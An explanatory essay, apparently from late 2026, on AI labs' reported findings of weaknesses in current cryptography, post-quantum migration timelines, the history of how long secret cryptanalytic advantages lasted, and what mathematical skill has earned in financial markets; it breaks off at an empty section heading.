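On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement about different discoveries, though few readers could tell at the time. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

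*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance tells those operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. In the guidance, the NSA doesn't claim that anyone has broken these methods. It also suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. This is only weak evidence that RSA still works at that size, because the NSA had approved 3,072-bit RSA years before.

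Many people assumed the warning was about Anthropic's lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the two, but Matishak and Martin wrote that the link was unclear and that the guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The next day, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

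### The unpublished weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cleared up the confusion in a joint statement. They disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the US government, which referred to them in its 2 December announcement.

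The lattice papers are therefore a reason to watch the new standards closely, while the unpublished weaknesses are a reason to adopt those standards sooner.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported on 6 December that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms or disclosed whether the findings weaken the algorithms or break them completely. The public also doesn't know how much an attack would cost, when the companies found the weaknesses, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The agencies described the threat as coming "alongside" concerns about quantum computing, which suggests but doesn't establish that an ordinary computer might be enough.

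Recht had attacked Aaronson for writing that the AI companies were almost certainly sitting on "one or more bombshells" in cryptography. The joint statement confirms that the companies had an unpublished finding, though not that it is a bombshell. It also weakens Recht's main argument, because the lack of quantum computers is not reassuring if ordinary computers can exploit the weakness.

### What a weakness can mean

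"Weakness" covers an enormous range. Take 2,048-bit RSA, purely as an example, since nobody has announced that it is affected. The best known attack takes about 2¹¹² steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers, would need the following times:

| Improvement in the attack | Steps left | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2¹¹² | 160 million years |
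| about a million times | 2⁹² | 160 years |
| about a billion times | 2⁸² | 2 months |
| about a trillion times | 2⁷² | 80 minutes |

A millionfold improvement would be major news among mathematicians but give a spy agency almost nothing, while a billionfold improvement would let a rich government break a few carefully chosen keys. The companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat could be true in either case.

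Larger keys would delay an attack. Breaking 3,072-bit RSA takes about 2¹²⁸ steps today, some 65,000 times as many as breaking the smaller key. If the billionfold improvement applied equally to both sizes, an attack that took two months against the smaller key would take about 10,000 years against the larger one. A discovery that changed how the work grows with key length would make this defense much weaker.

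Faster hardware and better software alone have made modest progress in factoring large numbers. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reports that AI has helped people factor two challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, through heavy computation rather than a new mathematical idea. By the standard formula for the best known method, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

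### Reading messages and forging signatures

Decrypting stored traffic is the hardest use of a code-breaking discovery to detect, because it leaves no trace. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading a website's encryption today does not protect messages that somebody copied last year. The value of decrypting those messages depends on how long their contents stay sensitive. The names of informants may matter for 30 years, but a credit card number is useless after the card expires.

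Forged signatures can give control as well as information. Computers accept a software update if the publisher has signed it, and browsers trust a website if a recognized authority has signed its certificate. Someone who could forge those signatures could install programs on other people's machines or impersonate a bank. With many cryptocurrencies, a forged signature is enough to move the money. A thief would have to avoid being noticed, though, because the price would collapse once people realized that anyone's coins could be stolen.

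Mass surveillance is practical only if each key is cheap to break, but sabotage and attacks on selected targets can be worthwhile even at a high cost per key. Suppose that breaking one key costs $1,000. Modern websites normally use a new key for each connection, so reading a million recorded connections would cost $1 billion, unless the attacker could reuse most of the work from one key to the next. A software publisher, however, may use one signing key for years. For $1,000, the attacker could forge an update that millions of computers would accept, though the attacker would still have to deliver it to them.

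Forging a signature is also riskier than eavesdropping, because the victim may keep a copy of the false update, and a signature that its supposed author never made is strong evidence that someone has broken the scheme. A government that could forge signatures might therefore do so only in an emergency.

### Hybrid encryption

The most effective defense already protects much of the web. Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, now uses ML-KEM. Most of these connections use a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an older method such as elliptic curves and derives the final key from both, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods to read anything.

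Suppose that there is a 5% chance that somebody secretly breaks the elliptic-curve method within ten years and a 2% chance that somebody breaks ML-KEM. If these events were independent, the chance that both fail would be

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. They aren't fully independent, because the same machine prover can work on both problems. The true figure is therefore probably higher, but it can't exceed 2%, the chance that the stronger method fails.

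An eavesdropper who only listens thus couldn't use a secret attack on elliptic curves to read roughly 70% of this traffic. But only about 2% of such traffic had this protection in early 2024, so nearly all the traffic that eavesdroppers recorded before then has only the older protection.

Hybrid key agreement also doesn't stop impersonation. Websites still mostly prove their identity with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and Ryan notes that post-quantum signatures are much less common than ML-KEM. An attacker who can forge the older signatures could pose as the website, agree on a hybrid key with the visitor and read everything. The attacker must control the connection while it is live, so this doesn't work on old recordings. Organizations have reasonably upgraded key agreement first, because recorded messages can't be protected afterward, but a break that works on ordinary computers would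 make upgrading signatures just as urgent.

### Migration deadlines

Most of the official timetable predates the December warning. NIST's transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), supports an executive order that President Trump signed in June. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, so the stopgap of using larger keys also has an end date. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST's standards will forbid RSA and elliptic curves altogether after 2035.

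| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | New equipment must use post-quantum algorithms | from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | first half of 2027 |
| Google | Full migration | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Key agreement | 2030 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Signatures | 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | No more RSA or elliptic curves | after 2035 |

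Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now. They know what the weaknesses are, so their decision to hurry is better evidence of concern than their public reassurance. But it doesn't prove that a break is imminent, since both companies also want to look responsible and can change their systems more easily than a hospital or bank can.

Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organizations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended a measured approach for most users. This is compatible with Ryan's advice to do nothing, which was for people who already use the new standards. Someone who still relies only on RSA or elliptic curves has much more reason to act.

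### Who holds the knowledge

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, denies that the field's foundations are crumbling. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should welcome attacks on ciphers, because they can trust a cipher only if it has survived serious scrutiny. AI can also help researchers find out how much work an attack must take. Goldwasser supports delaying publication when a discovery endangers systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her reading of the lattice papers agrees with the independent panel's.

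In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026), another cryptographer, also sees no immediate threat from Anthropic's lattice result but warns against dismissing it. The remaining disagreement is largely about secrecy. Recht and Aaronson, who agree on little else here, both thought Anthropic should have released the lattice papers once the rumors began. Waiting protected nobody, because no one could have used the attack.

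The unpublished weaknesses are harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Publishing an attack before people can replace the affected software would help criminals. But the US government knows about the weaknesses, and the NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Partly because of this dual role, Privacy International prefers disclosure to independent experts over secret sharing with intelligence agencies. If the weaknesses are usable, only the two companies and the US government currently have the leverage, and other countries can't tell how exposed they are.

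### Equipment that can't change

A browser can switch encryption methods in a routine update, but a satellite, a car or a controller in a power station may stay in service for 20 years. Some have the maker's public key fixed in a chip to prevent tampering, and these devices accept any update whose signature matches that key. If someone learns to forge the signature, they can sign a replacement key too, so the maker can't safely replace the key over the network and may have to send technicians to every device.

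The NSA told operators to identify equipment they can't update and decide which items to deal with first. It also wants new purchases to be ready for post-quantum algorithms, to avoid "costly hardware replacement." A buyer who installed 100,000 meters that can't change their encryption would have to spend $20 million replacing them, at $200 each, if someone made a mathematical discovery that broke it. Until the meters were replaced, anyone with the attack could use it against them, even if every browser in the country were safe.

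## Estimating how long a secret mathematical advantage lasts

A secret attack is useful until the target changes its system, though it may stop being exclusive sooner if somebody else finds it. Several organizations have made secret mathematical discoveries whose later history is now public, so estimates can be based on real durations.

| Secret | Who had it first | When outsiders had it | What the holder gained |
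|---|---|---|---|
| How to read Enigma, Germany's cipher machine | Poland, 1932–33 | Britain and France in 1939, when Poland told them; the public in the 1970s | Years of German military messages |
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, 1970–74 | 1976–77 | Almost nothing |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a general attack on ciphers that scramble bits | IBM and the NSA, 1970s | About 1990 | A stronger US encryption standard |
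| A weakness in SHA-0, a US standard for file fingerprints | The NSA, by 1995 | 1997–98 | An early repair of the standard |
| A new way to forge signatures that rely on MD5, an older fingerprint method | Probably a government, by February 2010 | A similar attack in 2007, this one in 2012 | At least two years of spying |

### How Rejewski read Enigma

Enigma looked like a typewriter with lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped six pairs of letters, then through three rotating drums to a reflecting drum and back, and lit the lamp for the cipher letter. The right-hand drum turned at every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing. Because of the reflecting drum, each setting swapped letters in pairs, so if typing x lit y, typing y at the same setting lit x.

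Until September 1938, German Enigma operators on the same network shared a secret starting position each day. For each message they chose a three-letter key and typed it twice, so the first and fourth of the six cipher letters that opened the message stood for the same unknown letter. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski explains in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980) how he exploited this. Suppose three messages from one day begin with dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. Their first and fourth letters pair d with v, v with p, and p with f, which gives the chain d → v → p → f. With about 80 messages, such chains cover the whole alphabet and close into loops, called cycles. In Rejewski's example, the cycles had 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters.

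The lengths always come in equal pairs, and an example with a six-letter alphabet shows why. Suppose the machine's first position swaps a with b, c with d, and e with f, while its fourth position swaps b with c, d with e, and f with a. If the first cipher letter is a, the operator typed b, so the fourth cipher letter is c. In the same way, c leads to e, and e leads back to a, completing a cycle of three letters. Starting from b gives the other three-letter cycle, b → f → d → b.

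If the plugboard also swaps a and d, the two letters change places in the cycles, which become d → c → e → d and b → f → a → b. Both cycles still have three letters.

Six cables can connect the plugboard in about 100 billion ways, and the drums had 6 × 26³ = 105,456 possible orders and positions, so there were about 10¹⁶ combinations. But the cycle lengths depended only on the drums, so the Poles had to search only the 105,456 drum settings. They built a device called a cyclometer to record the cycle lengths for every setting, and looked up each day's pattern in the resulting catalogue. Comparing the actual letters then gave them the plugboard.

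To build the catalogue, Rejewski first had to work out how the drums were wired. He wrote an equation for each of the first six letters of a message, with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand drum and everything else. In December 1932 French intelligence gave the Poles tables of German keys, which included the plugboard settings and so removed one unknown. Rejewski combined the equations to eliminate another. That left a few dozen candidates for the right-hand drum's wiring, and a second equation showed which was correct. The Germans changed the order of the drums from time to time, so each drum eventually sat on the right and he could solve for its wiring too.

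France had the tables but didn't break Enigma, so the mathematics was essential. The tables also mattered, because without them Rejewski would have needed two days with nearly the same drum setting but different plugboards. With 105,456 settings, the chance of two days matching exactly passes one half after about 380 days, and he would still have faced a long calculation. He also relied on lazy operators who chose keys like jjj, and on a lucky guess that the keyboard was connected to the drums in alphabetical order. According to the BBC's *How Poles cracked Nazi Enigma secret*, the British codebreaker Dilly Knox was still struggling with the wiring in July 1939.

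The Germans did not know about the break, but their routine changes kept spoiling it. They replaced the reflecting drum in November 1937, which made the catalogue out of date. In September 1938 they stopped using a common starting position, and Rejewski could no longer collect the cycles. His colleague Henryk Zygalski found another method, using stacks of perforated sheets. In December the Germans began choosing the three drums from a set of five, which raised the number of possible orders from 6 to 60.

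Poland lacked the machines and staff to keep up, and on 25 July 1939 it gave its methods to Britain and France. AMS's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* contrasts the tiny Polish group with the thousands of people who later worked on the British side. British decrypts helped convoys avoid German submarines. When the submarines adopted a machine with a fourth drum in February 1942, Britain lost access to their messages for about ten months, and regained it with the help of documents that sailors had seized from a sinking U-boat. The British protected the secret by sending reconnaissance planes to "discover" ships they already knew about. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked on the decrypts, thought that British codebreaking as a whole shortened the war by at least two years, though nobody can test that. Mathematics made the first break possible, but most of the wartime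 gain also depended on machines, captured documents and a large staff.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

GCHQ's James Ellis wanted to spare the armed forces the trouble of distributing secret keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone thought this was impossible, and that he changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterward, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. The receiver needed no shared secret because he helped hide the message. In January 1970, Ellis proved that a similar approach could work for written messages, but he had no practical method.

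In November 1973, Clifford Cocks devised an encryption method that was essentially RSA. Three researchers at MIT invented RSA independently in 1977, less than three and a half years later. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. He wrote it up in August 1976, some time after thinking of it, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method that November.

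GCHQ didn't deploy any of this, partly because nobody could be sure it was safe. Williamson noted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) that his method's security depended on nobody discovering a good algorithm for an eavesdropper. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), Cocks estimated that factoring a number N would take roughly N^(1/4) steps. For a modern 2,048-bit key, that is about 2⁵¹² steps, whereas the best method known today takes about 2¹¹². Caution was reasonable, but it meant that GCHQ gained no advantage from its secret. The method is also most valuable when strangers worldwide use it, which they can't do while it is secret.

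GCHQ also misjudged its lead. The historian Patrick Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption* that in July 1976 Ellis wrote a classified paper saying that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. They had a method a month later. By October an NSA official had concluded that the secret was out, but GCHQ didn't publicly acknowledge its own work until 1997. By then, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ was pressing the government to ban public-key encryption unless it held everyone's private keys.

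### Secrets inside two US standards

IBM's secret lasted longer. In the 1970s its researchers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which scrambles a message in 16 rounds. They knew of an attack that compares the encryptions of two similar messages. For example, the single-digit cipher from the Wi-Fi example adds a secret 9 and keeps only the last digit, which turns 3 into 2 and 5 into 4. The difference between the two digits stays 2, whatever the secret digit is. Real ciphers also contain steps that change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. With enough pairs of messages, an attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

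Don Coppersmith, who helped design the DES cipher, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After talks with the NSA, the company kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened the US lead over other countries. Outsiders began rediscovering parts of it in 1988, and publications in 1990 and soon afterward made it widely known. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. The full cipher was much harder to break. They later estimated that an attacker would need the victim's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker.

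The gain that IBM and the NSA have acknowledged was therefore defensive, and everyone who used DES shared it. Whether the NSA also used the technique to read foreign messages isn't public. Keeping the technique secret also left the design of DES unexplained, so for years many people suspected that it concealed a trap door.

The NSA's advantage from its discovery about SHA-0 lasted only a few years. A hash function such as SHA-0 fails if someone can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. The US government issued the standard in 1993. Two years later it added a one-bit rotation to one step, citing a technical weakness that it didn't describe. *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (Chabaud and Joux, 1998) describes an attack that needs about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ of a general search. On the corrected version, the attack was no faster than a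 general search. Xiaoyun Wang had found a similar attack in 1997.

Anyone could compare the original standard with the repaired one to see where to look for the flaw. Defenders often can't fix a flaw without giving outsiders such a clue. An agency that only wanted to exploit the flaw could have left the standard alone, and the secret might have lasted longer.

### The MD5 attack in Flame

Flame was a spying program that investigators discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had created two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, one harmless and one that could approve software. Microsoft's system signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the other.

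Marc Stevens, a Dutch researcher who had helped develop the public attacks on MD5, found a new variant in Flame, where he had expected to find his own method. In an announcement by CWI, his research institute, he said the variant had required "world-class cryptanalysis". CWI thought the makers had probably been working on it before June 2009, when Stevens and his colleagues released their own code.

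The makers of the Flame spyware hardly needed their secret attack on MD5. Fillinger and Stevens estimate in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that each collision took 2⁴⁹·³ steps, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. The public attack took about 27 times fewer steps, or 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵. Flame worked because Microsoft had overlooked one licensing service that still used MD5 eight years after Wang and others first broke it publicly. Most of the gain came from that oversight and from the people who built and planted the spyware.

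Using the attack also exposed it, because Fillinger and Stevens could reconstruct much of the method from a single forged certificate. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer quoted in Network Computing, had expected intelligence agencies to be "very reluctant" to risk a new technique by putting it in malware. The malware's makers may have cared less about exposing theirs because a public alternative already existed.

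### How often people find the same thing

Four of these gaps ended when outsiders found the same idea independently: about 6.4 years for Ellis's concept, 3.4 for Cocks's method, 16 for differential cryptanalysis and 3 for the flaw in SHA-0. The average is about 7 years. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year, it is roughly 14% a year, and there is an even chance that outsiders will rediscover a secret within about five years. The average excludes Enigma, because Poland told its allies, and Flame, because a better attack was already public.

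Four cases are too few for a precise estimate. They also exclude secrets that agencies still keep, so five years is probably too short. On the other hand, people remember a secret discovery mainly when the public version became famous, and many researchers look for results that could become famous.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of simultaneous discovery, such as calculus and the telephone, and (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961. INSEAD Knowledge notes that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same idea. A bigger weakness is that such lists include only ideas that more than one person had, so they don't show how many ideas occurred to just one person.

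Surveys that start with all the research in a field find much lower rates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several and estimates a chance of about 2–3% that somebody else publishes the same result during a project. If the same chance applied every year, most results would still be unmatched after 20 years. Important problems attract more people, however, which could raise the chance. At 10% a year, only 12% of discoveries would remain unmatched after 20 years.

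Merton put the emphasis on numbers as well. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people work on the problem, and that nobody knew how many were enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular attack in a year:

| Independent researchers | Chance per year that at least one finds it | Time until an even chance |
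|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |

The agency cases fit this pattern. Few people outside government studied ciphers in the early 1970s, when IBM found differential cryptanalysis. By 1995 there was an international research community, and SHA-0's flaw stayed secret for only two or three years. But the correction to SHA-0 also gave researchers a hint, so their number can't explain the whole difference.

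Secrecy can last much longer between communities that don't talk. Clancy cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for 20 years before a Soviet colleague showed him that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such questions. This was around the end of the Cold War. Nobody was hiding the results very carefully, but American mathematicians were working on other things.

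### What AI does to the estimate

Machine provers act like a sudden increase in the number of researchers. They shorten the life of a secret most when everyone already knows the target is valuable, as with a widely used cipher. In 2026, rival efforts reached several results at almost the same time, including two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on one day and closely related proofs about fluids on another. OpenAI and Anthropic also separately found the unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography. For targets widely known to be valuable, a lead of months over the other leading laboratories is a better guess than five years.

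Same-day announcements make the gap look smaller than it was. A laboratory that hears a rumor can rush to publish a result it already has, or run its own model on the problem. Knowing that an attack exists helps others find it even without details, and the correction to SHA-0 helped in this way. By issuing its December warning, the US government may therefore have shortened the life of the secret it was trying to protect.

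A thousand copies of one model also tend to try similar ideas, so they are not equivalent to a thousand independent researchers. The table's last row therefore exaggerates what one company gains by running more copies. Models with downloadable weights bring in many more users, but they trail the best commercial models by months. They are even further behind the laboratories' unreleased models, which are the most likely to find a new attack first.

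A leader could still have a lasting advantage even if each of its secrets is short-lived. If it finds ten useful attacks a month and its nearest rival finds each one three months later, the leader always holds about 30 that the rival lacks. This would work better for flaws in individual programs than for ciphers, because only a handful of ciphers protect most of the world's traffic.

Having many secrets at once looks safer than it is. Suppose a leader has 20 attacks, and each has a 25% chance of staying secret for two years. If the chances are independent, at least one survives with a probability of

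1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

But a rival that trains an equally strong model may find nearly all of them within weeks, so in the worst case the chance is close to 25%.

Even then the attacks might keep working. A rival government that finds one may use it rather than warn the victims, which ends the leader's monopoly but leaves the vulnerability open. The Flame malware exploited MD5 eight years after the public break, and some industrial equipment takes longer than that to replace. By contrast, Enigma's users kept changing their procedures even though they didn't know anyone was reading their messages. Regularly replacing a cipher is the only defense that doesn't depend on knowing whether someone has broken it.

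## Measuring what mathematical skill earns in financial markets

Finance provides the best record of what mathematical talent can earn, because mathematicians founded some of the most profitable funds. A good trading method, like an agency's attack on a cipher, is a secret. It makes money until rivals find it, and every order reveals a little of it by moving prices.

### The Medallion fund

Jim Simons, a prize-winning geometer who had broken codes for the US government, founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982. The firm runs hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools for institutions and rich people. His early colleagues included Leonard Baum, another codebreaker, who had helped invent an algorithm for finding hidden patterns in noisy sequences. The firm later hired speech-recognition researchers from IBM.

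Before fees, its main fund, Medallion, returned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. Its fees rose to 5% of assets and 44% of profits, which would leave investors a return of about 34% in a year when the fund made 66%. Fees were lower at first, and Fortune (2024) puts the average return after fees at almost 40% through 2023. The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* puts trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, most of which went to employees.

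The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion at the start of 1988 would have grown to almost $400 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. But nobody could have left much money in the fund for that long, because at the same rate $1 billion would have become about $4 quadrillion, several times all the wealth in the world. Medallion has been closed to outside money since 1993 and pays out its profits, which kept it at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year.

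Renaissance also runs funds that outsiders can invest in. In 2018, Medallion gained 76%, while two of these gained 8.5% and 3.2%. Much the same talent produced such different returns because the outside funds use different strategies, which can absorb more money. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that the outside funds still gained 12.3% and 22.4% in the first ten months of 2026.

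### How a 51% edge adds up

Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that the firm's Medallion fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. That is enough to profit reliably over millions of trades. Suppose a trader makes n independent $1 bets, each with a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $1. The expected gain is 2 cents per bet, or 0.02 × n dollars in total, while the typical effect of luck is about √n dollars, which grows more slowly as n increases.

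| Bets | Expected gain | Typical effect of luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | $10 | 54% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | almost 100% |

The bets come from weak statistical signals. For example, a stock that fell sharply today is slightly more likely to rise tomorrow. The calculation depends heavily on the bets being independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.01, the effect of luck over 10,000 bets rises from $100 to about $1,000, and the chance of being ahead falls to 58%.

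Real signals are also hard to tell from false ones. A useless rule, right half the time, will win at least 5,100 of 10,000 past bets about 2% of the time. A machine that tests a million useless rules will find more than 20,000 that look as good as a rule that is truly right 51% of the time. A machine prover can use Lean to check a proof within minutes, but a trader may need thousands of new bets to find out whether a signal is real.

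### Why a fund can be too big

A large order costs more per share than a small one because the buyer takes the cheapest shares on offer first and then has to pay more for the rest. Traders often assume that this extra cost, per dollar traded, grows with the square root of the order's size.

Suppose each bet is on a price that will move 1% up or down. An edge of 51% is then worth 0.02% of the order, or $200 per million dollars. If trading costs $100 on a $1 million order, the expected profit on an order of x million dollars is

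200x − 100x^(3/2).

| Order | Gain before costs | Trading cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $50 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $1 million | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| $1.78 million | $356 | $237 | $119 |
| $4 million | $800 | $800 | $0 |
| $9 million | $1,800 | $2,700 | −$900 |

Beyond $1.78 million, a larger order earns less, even though the prediction is just as good. This is why a fund like Medallion returns money to its investors that other funds would keep.

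If e is the edge in dollars per million and c the cost of a $1 million order, the highest possible profit per bet is (4/27) × e³/c². In this example, raising accuracy from 51% to 52% doubles the edge, which multiplies that profit by eight, and halving the cost would multiply it by four. A small improvement in accuracy could therefore greatly increase a superhuman forecaster's profit. But the formula assumes that other traders don't react. In practice, people who keep losing to the same buyer demand better prices or stop trading.

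### Theorems, data and borrowed money

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that he attributes Medallion's success to low trading costs, employees who stay and keep its secrets, and the decision to keep the fund small. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about the firm, adds better data and plenty of cheap loans. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* lists powerful computers, more signals and better models for allocating money. Some of this work is mathematical, but none of these three sources mentions a theorem.

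The loans alone could explain much of the headline figure. A fund that borrows $9 for every $1 of its own can return 66% by earning only 6.6% on its positions after interest. But lenders offer such terms only to funds with very steady profits, so the loans multiplied the returns from Medallion's skill and couldn't have replaced that skill. Public information doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. Most likely, statistical skill was essential and new theorems contributed very little.

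The best example of a formula that made money is the one for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The mathematician Edward Thorp says he was using a version of it privately in the late 1960s. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973, and traders were soon using it on pocket calculators. Thorp's fund still earned about 15% a year after fees until 1988, so having the formula before others did can't have been its only advantage.

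### The speed races

Some trading profits depend on being first. When the price of a stock changes on one exchange, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders rush to accept them while the firms that made them rush to cancel. Records of completed trades don't show who lost such a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange messages that include the failed attempts.

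They found about one race per minute for each large British stock, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only half the smallest possible price step, but they estimated the total at about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?* gives their range as $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Light travels at most 3 kilometers in 10 millionths of a second, so the winner needs the shortest connection and the fastest chips. A large AI model is far too slow to take part, though it could help design the chips. A machine that won every race would still earn less than Medallion did in a good year, unless the true prize is near the top of the range.

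### Long-Term Capital Management

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management included Scholes and Robert C. Merton, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on options. Their fund looked for pairs of nearly identical investments with slightly different prices. For example, a newly issued US government bond often costs a little more than an older one because it is easier to sell. The fund bought the cheaper bond, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the prices to converge.

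The gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make them worthwhile. It had about $4.8 billion of its own at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, and held investments worth about $125 billion. A net loss of less than 4% on those investments would have wiped out its own money.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Frightened investors everywhere wanted whatever was safest and easiest to sell, so the gaps widened all at once. The fund's models had treated its many bets as largely independent, and other firms that held the same bets were selling too. As in the example with a correlation of 0.01, spreading money over many positions gave much less protection than it seemed to. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organized a rescue in which 14 banks put $3.6 billion into the fund.

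Many of the gaps eventually closed, and the banks got their money back with a small profit. The partners were partly right about where prices would end up, but the fund had borrowed too much to wait, and a better theorem about bond prices wouldn't have helped with that. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, treated excessive borrowing as the main policy issue.

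### Returns in 2025 and 2026

Hedge funds earned about 12.6% in 2025, their best year since 2009, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Turn Chaos Into Cash for Best Gains in 16 Years* (2026). D.E. Shaw, a quantitative firm founded by a computer scientist, gained up to 28%, as Kumar (2026) reports in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*. One of its funds had gained another 27.7% by the end of July 2026, according to Hedgeweek.

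TCI made the largest profit, earning $18.9 billion for its clients in 2025, which Institutional Investor calls the biggest annual gain ever. TCI studies companies' businesses and buys large stakes in a small number of them, so it relies far more on judgment about those companies than on mathematics.

The trading firm Jane Street took in even more, $39.6 billion in 2025 with 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That is about $11 million per employee, though it is revenue before costs and includes gains on stakes in private companies. Sen, writing for Reuters, attributes strong results in early 2026 partly to machine-aided trades lasting from several minutes to days, and partly to stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. Jane Street doesn't report earnings from its AI systems separately, so their contribution can't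 be worked out from its revenue.

In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, trace part of the loss to bad bets in Asia and part to the firm's investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies with borrowed money. Situational Awareness fell 67% that month and sold most of its publicly traded holdings to the rival firm Citadel at more than 10% below their market value, according to Fortune (2026). Like Long-Term Capital Management, the fund had to sell at a bad time, but it kept its stake in Anthropic and was still up 80% for the year.

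### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

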